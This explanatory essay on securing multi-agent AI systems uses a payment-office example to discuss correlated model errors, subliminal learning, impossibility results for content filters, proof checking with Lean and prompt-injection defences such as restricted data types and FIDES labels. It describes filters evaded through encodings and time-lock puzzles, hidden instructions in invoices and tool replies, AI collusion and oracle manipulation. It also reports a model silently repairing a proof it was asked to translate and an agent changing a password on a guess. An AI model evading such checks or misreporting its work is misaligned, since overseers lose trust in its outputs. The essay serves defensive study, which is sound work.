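Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. One set covered 71 models and more than 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Another set covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question. In that set, when two models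 were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who both got a question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. As with the students' geometry, the question itself can be the source of the shared mistake. But models also agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

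Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The researchers cite work by Goel and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different measure. Better models are still wrong together less often because they make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

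The rate of agreement matters because two wrong answers can win a three-way vote only if they match. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, and the three wrong options are equally likely, a wrong answer wins about 1.0% of the time. If two wrong models instead agree 60% of the time, a wrong answer wins about 1.7% of the time. The figure would be higher if the models also tended to fail on the same questions.

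The researchers also simulated up to 20 employers filling the same job, each using a language model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. Even when every employer picked its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Part of the agreement between rankings was legitimate, since some applicants suit a job better than others. But an applicant whom one model misjudged couldn't count on another model to correct the mistake.

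These measurements cover models from 2025 and earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Mixing models can also lower performance. In a small trial of 13 mixed teams, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that coordinated teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

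### Traits that pass through training

Two services can also share a trait because one learned from the other's output. Cloud and colleagues described a surprising form of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers prompt a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquires the obsession, even though the numbers never mention cats.

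The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the model developers start from before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in one of Google's Gemma models. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, other methods of fine-tuning may carry less risk. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

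In all these experiments, the trait passed through training, which changed the student's weights. Reading a list of numbers doesn't change a planner's weights, so the experiments don't show that reading a message could transmit a trait in this way.

The company could still open this route by accident. Suppose both services come from the same base model, and the company fine-tunes the planner on a year of the reader's saved reports. The planner might pick up one of the reader's habits, such as rounding amounts up, even if the reports contained no amounts and an employee had approved every one. Both services would then have the habit, and closing the channel between them wouldn't remove it.

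## Whether a checker can tell right content from wrong

To notice a shared habit of rounding amounts up, something has to examine the amounts. Suppose the company puts a checker between the reader and the planner, and tells it to pass a report only if the content is correct. This would enforce the second of the four definitions of semantic isolation. A short argument suggests that no such checker can work:

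1. To let only correct content cross, the boundary must judge whether each message is right for its receiver.
2. No general procedure can make that judgement for every message.
3. So every checker lets some errors through or blocks some sound messages.

### What the checker has to judge

The first step is hard to dispute, and the words "for its receiver" mean that a checker needs information about how each receiver uses a message. Suppose the boiler firm's $4,800 includes $800 of tax. The planner needs $4,800, but a service that fills in the company's tax return may need $4,000. A kernel, by contrast, can carry both figures without any information about tax.

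One of two reasons to accept the second step is that the checker lacks information, as with the boiler firm's claim of forty hours. If everything the checker can consult is the same for an honest bill and a dishonest one, its verdict must be wrong for one of them.

The other reason is that a checker might have all the relevant facts and still be unable to compute whether a message is acceptable. Several theorems support this, but a payment office only partly meets their conditions.

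### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether the program's behavior has a given property. The theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever order a payment above $5,000. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P in a sealed area where P can't order anything, and orders a payment of $6,000 if P finishes. Q breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

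In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply the theorem to language models, which can read and write programs. The theorem implies that no checker can reliably recognise every harmful program in a model's messages. They acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

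Rice's theorem is about programs, and most of the reader's reports contain none. The truth of "The firm is owed $4,800" depends on an invoice and some work on a boiler, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that judges many programs correctly and rejects the rest. Such a checker lets no harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones.

A partitioning kernel avoids the problem by stopping a program when it tries to write outside its own memory, so it doesn't need to predict whether the program will. The company can likewise have ordinary software refuse any payment order above $5,000 when it arrives.

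### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules this method can enforce. His monitors watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break the rule. A monitor of this kind has no information about the program's future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. The rule must therefore meet three conditions:

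- It judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. "No program waits more than ten seconds for a device" is also one, because the rule is broken as soon as a program has waited longer than that. "No program waits forever for a device" is not, because a program that has waited a year might still get the device tomorrow.

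A ban on information flow fails the first condition because whether one value influenced another depends partly on what the second would have been in other runs. A monitor therefore can't exactly enforce noninterference, or bounded influence, which compares how the planner behaves under two different reports. The seL4 proof avoids this limit because it analyses the kernel's code and so covers all possible runs in advance.

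A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. In one of Schneider's examples, the monitor halts any program that tries to send a message after reading a file, so it only has to remember whether the program has read a file. This stops a program from sending a file's contents, but it also stops one that reads a weather forecast from a file and then sends an unrelated birthday greeting.

The rule "never report a wrong amount" seems to meet all three conditions, since the bad thing happens when the reader delivers the report. But Schneider notes that some safety properties still can't be enforced by any monitor. His monitors decide by computing from the steps they observe, and those steps don't include the hours the boiler firm actually worked.

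### Two theorems about filters

Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem that does apply to messages of limited length. They start from the reasonable requirement that a checker that forbids a message because of its content should also forbid an encoded version that the recipient can decode. The theorem assumes that a model can put its output into any code a user describes, and that the checker doesn't know which codes the user can decode.

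For any permitted message x and any forbidden message y, some encoding turns y into x. Since x might be y in encoded form, the checker must forbid x as well. The checker therefore has to forbid everything or permit everything.

The theorem assumes that the sender and the recipient cooperate. The planner reads the reader's report as plain English and has no private code in which $48,000 means something else, so the theorem doesn't cover a misread invoice. It is more relevant to the collusion between AI systems that Drexler wanted to prevent. It also requires the checker to forbid any message that might hide something, however unlikely, whereas a company would weigh the probabilities. Glukhov and colleagues recognise one way around the theorem, which is to allow only messages from a pre-approved list, but this makes the model less useful.

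In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a more practical limit, the checker's computing time. For messages going into a model, they assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. Otherwise, they argue, the company could put its effort into training a trustworthy model to replace the untrusted one.

The paper's main theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic way to hide a message so that the sender can make the puzzle quickly, but nobody can open it without a long computation. If such puzzles exist, there is a language model that can recover and follow harmful instructions hidden in one, while any filter faster than the model lacks the time to tell those prompts from innocent ones.

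A further theorem covers filters on the model's outputs and allows the filter to run for longer than the model. For every model M, there is a second model, about as fast, and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard directly.

These theorems show that some models defeat every filter of the stated kind. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often come before real attacks. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will protect any model from any sender. But the theorems don't give the error rate of a particular filter on a particular model, and they have little bearing on honest mistakes, because nobody deliberately hides those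 in a puzzle. They also don't rule out checks that look inside the model, because the filters they cover don't have full access to its workings.

### What a 1% miss rate means

The argument's conclusion therefore holds for a checker that has to handle unrestricted text, but mainly because the checker lacks information. The conclusion is also weak, because it would be true even of a checker that made one mistake in a billion messages, which most companies would gladly accept. The important questions are how often the checker is wrong and how much harm each mistake does.

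Suppose the reader, running for a large company, sends a million reports a year and 10,000 of them are wrong. A checker that misses 1% of the wrong reports lets 100 through. If it also blocks 1% of the 990,000 sound reports, it blocks 9,900 sound reports along with 9,900 wrong ones, so half of the reports it sends to employees for review are sound.

This checker is still worth having. It reduces the share of wrong reports among those reaching the planner from one in 100 to about one in 9,800. If each wrong report costs $500, the annual loss falls from $5 million to $50,000, not counting the cost of reviewing 19,800 blocked reports.

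But a kernel that stopped only 99% of stray writes would be a poor basis for certifying an autopilot. The 100 missed reports might also include the most damaging ones, and an attacker can search for wording that the checker misses, so an average miss rate is little help in estimating the damage from missed reports or the risk of a deliberate attack.

### Who checks the checker

To notice that a report has left out "less $1,000 if you return the old pump", a checker has to understand the sentence, which in practice takes another language model. The checker is then itself an AI service with the supplier's text in its context window, and it can misread that text or follow an instruction in it, just as the reader can. The company could add a second checker to check the first, but the second would need to understand the sentence too. Ball and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask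 how anyone would align a filter as powerful as the model, that is, make sure it acts as people intend.

Checkers can still be useful despite this regress. The company can give a checker an easier job than the reader's, such as comparing a finished report with the invoice. It can also give the checker no tools and allow it only two outputs, "pass" and "block", so that an intruder who fools the checker still can't use it to send money.

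In OpenAI's tests with human attackers, having a second copy of the retrained model check the first copy's responses reduced the share of tasks in which attackers succeeded from 11.7% to 7.1%. Attackers still got past both copies in some tasks, perhaps because the copies had the same weaknesses. Adding more checkers of the same kind can lower the rate further, but it can't guarantee a correct result. A guarantee requires a final checker that can recognise a correct result without understanding the supplier's text.

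### Programs that arrive with proofs

In the 1990s, computer scientists found a way to check that a program obeys a safety policy without trusting its supplier. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that an operating system's kernel publish the policy, which might say what memory a program may read or write. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), named after this technique, that the host can check the proof quickly, without using cryptography or consulting anyone else.

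It works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose a program writes to place number i in a table with places 0 to 99. The proof must show that i is always between 0 and 99, perhaps by citing an earlier instruction that stops the program if it isn't. The kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which it can do without any information about the table's purpose.

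This is compatible with Rice's theorem because the kernel never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects every program that lacks a valid proof, including safe programs whose programmers couldn't find one. The designers accepted this in return for a kernel that lets through no program that breaks the policy.

A report to the planner could include a proof of this kind for some of its claims. The boiler firm's charge is within the order's $5,000 limit because 40 hours × $120 per hour = $4,800, and a short program can check that. But the proof assumes that the firm worked forty hours, and logic alone can't establish that. Proof-carrying code doesn't have this problem because its policy is about the program itself, which the kernel can inspect.

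### What Lean checks

Mathematicians use a similar method. In the programming language Lean, they can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. An untrusted AI model can write the proof, because Lean's check doesn't depend on who wrote it.

OpenAI tried this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results, along with Lean versions of many proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

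*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) says the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. That fits the idea that Lean would have caught the mistake, but a single sign error affected all three, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. For example, a programmer may want to prove that a program sorts lists but write a formal statement that requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so Lean will correctly accept the proof. According to a passage quoted in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2026), an expert still has to judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended mathematical meaning.

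The Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, with both a written proof and a Lean version. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, an AI service, GPT-6 Astra, produced and verified the Lean version in 17 hours.

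Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they don't match. At one point, the written proof bounds the size of a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. At another point, both the bound and the argument for it are different. The paper claims only that the Lean version gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

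A much simpler example shows how this can happen. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a bad proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepts any valid proof of the right statement, so the model succeeded by repairing the argument it was supposed to translate.

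The damage in the Navier–Stokes case may be small. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people have strong grounds to believe the theorem but weaker grounds to rely on the paper's intermediate steps. The company could face the same problem if a checker approved the reader's total but not its explanation, and the planner later used the explanation for another decision.

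Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs finish, because settling an ambiguity in a mathematical text can require solving an arbitrarily hard problem. Like Rice's theorem, this claim is about a single procedure that must handle every possible input, so a person or a model could still translate many ordinary theorems correctly.

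Even with these gaps, Lean greatly reduces how much people have to interpret. The written Navier–Stokes proof is more than 120 pages long. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the formal statement and its definitions, and let the computer check the steps of the proof.

### A simple controller in reserve

Proofs have to be ready before a program runs, but engineers can also check each result as it appears and keep a reliable substitute for bad ones. Lui Sha described this approach in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) explains that Sha's design switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one, so the whole system gains the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second. The slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, add a safety check that determines when to switch.

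For example, a company might want to use a fast new sorting program that nobody has verified. After each run, a small verified program checks that the output contains exactly the original items and that each adjacent pair is in the right order. For 1,000 names, checking the order takes 999 comparisons. If the check fails, or the new program takes too long, an old, slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however bad the new program is.

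This approach, now usually called run-time assurance, suits machine learning in aircraft because engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. Suppose a network steers a drone at 20 metres per second inside a permitted area that the drone must not leave. A simple controller can always turn the drone away from the edge within 50 metres, and a safety check measures the drone's position ten times a second. The drone covers at most 2 metres between checks, so the simple controller has to take over if the drone is within 52 metres of the edge at any check.

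The engineers then have to verify the simple controller, the check and the switch. If these work and the position readings are accurate, the drone stays inside no matter what the network does. Sometimes the simple controller will take over when the network was about to turn anyway, which again blocks some sound behaviour. The arrangement also needs resource isolation, because otherwise a faulty network could disable the simple controller by overwriting its memory or using up its processor time.

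The company could treat "hold the payment and ask an employee" as its simple controller. This works well for a doubtful invoice, but it isn't always safe. Holding the painters' advance over the weekend, for example, would break the company's agreement with them. Sha's approach requires a fallback that is acceptable in every situation where the check might fail, and an office may not have one.

### How much of the payment work has a specification

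Proof-carrying code, Lean and run-time assurance all depend on a specification that someone other than the sender wrote, and on facts the checker can get without trusting the sender. The company's three services differ in how much of their work meets these conditions.

| Service | What an ordinary program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The amount, account and date match the planner's order, and the company hasn't already paid | Very little |
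| Planner | The charge equals hours times rate and is within the order, and the account is on file | Whether the firm did the work, or whether a cracked boiler should delay the painters |
| Reader | The items on an invoice add up to its total, and reported figures appear in the email's text | Whether the report includes everything important, or what an unclear sentence means |

Some of these checks work well. If the boiler firm's invoice lists forty hours at $120, a program can multiply them to get $4,800 and reject the misread total of $48,000, even if it can't tell that the extra zero is a coffee stain. But the multiplication wouldn't reveal a missing discount, or that the firm had billed forty hours for thirty hours' work.

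The payer's job is so well specified that the company might not need an AI model for it. The reader's job is the hardest to specify, which is also why the company uses a language model for it. Independent specifications are therefore rarest for the jobs where the company depends most on AI.

### Models that check other models

The company has to use people or other models to check the rest of the reader's work. The measurements are encouraging for some kinds of error and poor for others. For example, the coordinators that Kim, Gu and colleagues studied reduced omissions much more than numerical errors, but the company most wants its checker to catch wrong amounts.

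Newer models can do well when told where to look. Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to two passages of the Navier–Stokes proof, telling it each time that they suspected a bad translation, and it found each mismatch with the Lean code in a little over three minutes. These two results don't show how many mismatches the model would find without such hints, or how often it would report one that wasn't there.

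The same model had repaired the bad proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 when asked to translate it. This suggests that the company should ask its checker whether the report matches the invoice, not just for a correct report. If the checker corrected the figures without mentioning it, the company wouldn't know that its reader made mistakes. The checker would also need the original invoice, since a wrong figure usually can't be spotted from the report alone.

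People can check meaning too, but they are slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results. A company that received 19,800 blocked reports a year would have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because an employee who rejects few reports may start approving them without reading them.

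The company can measure its checker's miss rate by planting errors in old reports. If it plants 299 and the checker catches them all, the company can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind, because a checker that missed 1% would catch all 299 less than 5% of the time. The company would need to plant about three million to show, with the same confidence, that the miss rate is below one in a million. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and the company can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody there has thought of.

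## Limiting and labelling what a message can change

A company can test a checker only on mistakes people have imagined. Limiting what any report may change also helps against unforeseen mistakes, because the limit applies even when no one recognises the mistake. Jing and colleagues want an agent's message to other agents to remain "a bounded contribution", which is close to the definition of semantic isolation as bounded influence.

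The simplest limit is on which services may write to each other. IsolateGPT runs third-party applications in separate environments and lets them interact only through defined interfaces that require permission. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that this added less than 30% overhead to most of the queries tested. But the reader already has permission to write to the planner, so this limit doesn't stop the $48,000 report. The company has to restrict what the message can contain or keep track of what it affects.

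### Messages with no room for a sentence

*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting an agent in two. A quarantined agent reads text from strangers, and a privileged agent, which never sees that text, chooses all the actions. The quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

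Their design relaxes the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In Willison's version, the privileged model receives no information from the stranger's text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that the quarantined model might find an email address and store it in a variable, which the privileged model can use by name without seeing its contents. This is enough to forward an invoice to an employee, but a planner can't decide whether to pay an invoice without any information about it.

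A strict message format doesn't provide the same protection if one of its fields can hold free text. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction hidden in a tool's reply in JSON, a common data format, is still well-formed data.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test their approach:

- A shopping agent chooses products. The quarantined agent turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is.
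- A scheduling agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent passes on a list of time slots and puts the description of the meeting in a variable that the privileged agent can't read.
- A coding agent fixes bugs. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and passes on the number of a file and the line numbers where the bug appears.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, restricted types | Successful attacks, ordinary design | Successful attacks, restricted types |
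|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, because a time slot or a score contains nearly everything the privileged agent needs. The coding agent fixed roughly 58 fewer of the 247 bugs in the test, a loss of about a third of its successes. It was told where to look but not given the explanation of what was wrong. Jacob and colleagues seem to have scored the restricted agent with the attack text present and the ordinary one without it, so the true loss may be a little smaller.

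The zeros in the last column are impressive, but the test was narrow. An attack on the coding agent counted as successful only if the agent created a particular file, and the quarantined agent had no way to pass on that request. An attacker could still make the quarantined agent report the wrong lines, which would waste the privileged agent's time or lead it to damage working code. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

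The shopping agent has some protection against false reviews because it uses the median of the scores. If a product has nine reviews, one dishonest review can't move the median beyond the range of the other eight, but five can set it to almost anything. The protection comes from having several independent sources, which the company usually doesn't have for an invoice.

### Counting what a message can do

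Information theory gives a way to measure these restrictions. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among 8 options carries 3 bits. A report of 200 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry up to

200 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 3,100 bits

If everything else about the planner is fixed, including any random choices it makes, 8 possible messages can produce at most 8 different behaviours. The company can run the planner on all 8 and look at the results, much as partition B's engineers could test every possible fuel figure. If the reader can also send nothing, the company has a ninth case to test.

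A realistic payment form needs more than 3 bits. Suppose the reader fills in the type of request (8 options), an amount in whole dollars up to $5,000, and a date in the next 60 days. That allows

8 × 5,001 × 60 ≈ 2.4 million forms, or about 21 bits

An ordinary program could check each of the 2.4 million cases against the company's payment limits, though nobody would inspect that many by hand. The form has no field for a bank account, because the payer can look that up in the company's own records.

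The limit on the amount also restricts how much information a form can carry. Without it, a sender could encode an entire letter in one long whole number, using two digits for each character. A planner probably wouldn't decode the letter and obey it, but the company could no longer rule this out by counting the possible forms. Even with the limit, a hundred forms of 21 bits can carry 2,100 bits between them. The experiments on subliminal learning also showed that a model can pick up a trait by training on lists of numbers, so the company shouldn't assume that its saved forms are harmless training data.

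*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes a similar restriction for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke worried that a very capable oracle might choose answers that manipulate its readers into giving it more control. One of their designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a short list of answers, which leaves little room for manipulation. Whoever writes the list still has to make sure that every answer on it is safe to receive, since the oracle decides which one to give.

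That condition is more important than the number of bits. The choice between "pay" and "do not pay" is a single bit, but a wrong "pay" loses $4,800 if the boiler firm never did the work, and could lose $1 million if the bit approved a purchase of that size. A wrong "do not pay" can also do harm, for example by holding back the painters' advance. Limiting the number of bits limits how many things the planner might do, but the company's loss depends on how bad the worst of them is. Changing "pay" to "pay $500 now and the rest when an employee confirms the work" could protect the company more than cutting the list from eight options to two.

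A short list also leaves out unexpected news. The form can include "problem with the job, ask an employee", which would cover the cracked boiler, but it probably wouldn't have an option for "the building will be too cold to paint". The reader could put the firm's full email in a variable that the planner can forward to an employee but can't read, and the employee might then think of the painters. The stranger's text bypasses the planner but still reaches the employee, so an attack that changes the text can mislead them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes this about an email composed from calendar data.

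### Labels that follow the data

Labels let services keep using ordinary language while limiting what their messages can change. An integrity label records how far the source of a piece of data is trusted. Software keeps the label with the data and checks it before any important action.

The idea comes from Kenneth Biba, who worked on the security of military computers in the 1970s. His strict rule prevents a program from reading data less trustworthy than itself and from writing to anything more trustworthy. In a milder version, a program may read any data, but its integrity level then drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. *SPA* (2026) applies Biba's principle to AI agents, so that low-integrity data shouldn't influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

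The best-documented system of this kind is FIDES, which a team at Microsoft describes in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). In its simplest form, there are two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and combining data follows one rule:

trusted + trusted = trusted, and anything + untrusted = untrusted

When a language model writes something, the software gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context window. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context affected a particular sentence, so the software cautiously assumes that all of them did.

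FIDES also labels secrecy by recording who may read each piece of data. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. *APPA* (2026), a later system, uses the same two-part scheme. When it combines two sources, it keeps only the readers that both allow and the lower of the two levels of trust.

### One email, step by step

Suppose the company installs a system like FIDES and lets the payer act only on trusted orders. The boiler firm then sends its invoice for $4,800.

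1. The company's instructions, its purchase order and its list of bank accounts start out trusted. The invoice starts out untrusted, because anyone could have written it.
2. The reader takes in the invoice. Its context window now contains untrusted text, so its report is untrusted, including the parts it copied correctly.
3. The planner reads the report next to the purchase order and decides to pay. Its context is now untrusted too, and so is the order it sends.
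4. The software around the payer sees the label and refuses the order.

The refusal would stop both the hidden instruction in the intruder's version of the invoice, however the intruder worded it, and the $48,000 report. But because the software checks only the label, it would also refuse the correct order for $4,800. With this rule alone, no supplier's email could lead to a payment.

FIDES reduces the problem in two ways. If adding a result to the planner's context would make the context untrusted, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner stays trusted and can still forward the report. The software also labels each part of an action separately, so the company could require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in its body.

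The planner can also send a question about the variable to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only in a set form. For example, the question could be whether the email requests payment for an existing order, with yes and no as the only possible answers. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a yes-or-no value. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer because the stranger's influence is "limited to 1 bit". As with the payment form, whether accepting it is wise depends on what the answer controls.

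### Endorsement

The company needs an exception to pay the invoice. This exception is called endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat low-trust data as trusted, usually after a check. For example, a short program might confirm that 40 hours × $120 is $4,800, that the total is within the order, and that the company hasn't already paid. The program then relabels the amount as trusted for this one payment, and the payer sends the money to the account on file.

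*The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* gives exact rules for endorsement in a small programming language for AI agents. Endorsing a value changes its integrity label but not the value itself or its secrecy, so a secret password stays secret after someone endorses it. If untrusted data led the program to the endorsement, the result remains untrusted, so an email can't become trusted by influencing the planner to endorse it. To satisfy this last rule, the company should run its check on every report, instead of letting the planner read a report before deciding whether to check it.

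Endorsement doesn't change the value, so it doesn't correct errors in it. If the firm worked only thirty hours, its bill for forty still passes the check, and the company overpays by $1,200 on an order that its software now labels as trusted. The original label kept the mistake from reaching the payer until the bill was endorsed, so the company is protected only from errors that the check catches.

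Accountants have long had a better check for this case. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses protect their records differently from armies. A business lets people change important records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, which Clark and Wilson called well-formed transactions. A procedure that takes in outside data must either reject it or turn it into a valid record, which is a form of endorsement. Businesses also divide a transaction among several people so that no one can commit fraud alone. In Clark and Wilson's example, a business should pay for goods only after separate steps have authorised the order, recorded the delivery, and recorded the invoice.

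In the boiler example, the equivalent of recording the goods would be a note from an employee who saw how long the engineers worked, since analysing the email could not reveal this. If the invoice lists forty hours and the note records thirty, the program does not endorse the amount.

Recent systems also divide duties among AI agents. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, one agent can write a program that another runs after an approval step. The approval covers only the exact bytes of the program, so it doesn't apply if the program is later changed, just as an employee's approval of a $4,800 payment wouldn't cover a payment of $9,000. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels across several agents, lets a model cite evidence that a risky action is acceptable, but the model's explanation alone can't authorise the action.

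People can make the decision when no program can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends human approval for some endorsements, and cites work that reduces the number of approval requests by planning around untrusted data. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of too many requests, and that attackers can manipulate the people who approve them.

### What labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks hidden in the data. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, compared with 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off and none with them on.

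FIDES got its perfect score with its policies on only after the researchers examined and reclassified three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successful. Across all the agents they tested, the results they discounted included attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking a secret. Discounting these attacks is reasonable in a test of hijacking, but a changed amount in a report is the kind of error the company worries about. The researchers had also labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and a field it wrongly labels as trusted would be unprotected.

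The cost in usefulness was large. These are the shares of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

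Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks without policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with policies. It did better with o1, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model, completing 16 percentage points more than the ordinary agent under the same policies. With the policies off, it completed only 6.3 points fewer than the ordinary agent. Newer models would probably use the variables even better.

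A better model can't remove all the loss, though. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted. FIDES then blocks the payment, as its designers intended. About 44% of the banking tasks depended on the data in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The company's payments are much more like the banking tasks. The yes-or-no answers might help here, but the tested version didn't use them.

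Another weakness is that an integrity label records only where information came from, so it doesn't stop a model from reasoning badly from trusted information or ignoring information it needs. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the trusted amounts and dates, but not the untrusted descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. FIDES allowed this because only trusted data had affected the decision, even though the decision was partly a guess.

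Labels also tend to spread until they are useless. If the planner works all day in one context window, a single email in the morning means everything it writes that afternoon is labelled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. This would bring labels closer to counting bits, but an estimate can't give the same guarantee as a strict rule. It is simpler to start the planner with an empty context window for each email, as long as it doesn't need to remember the others.

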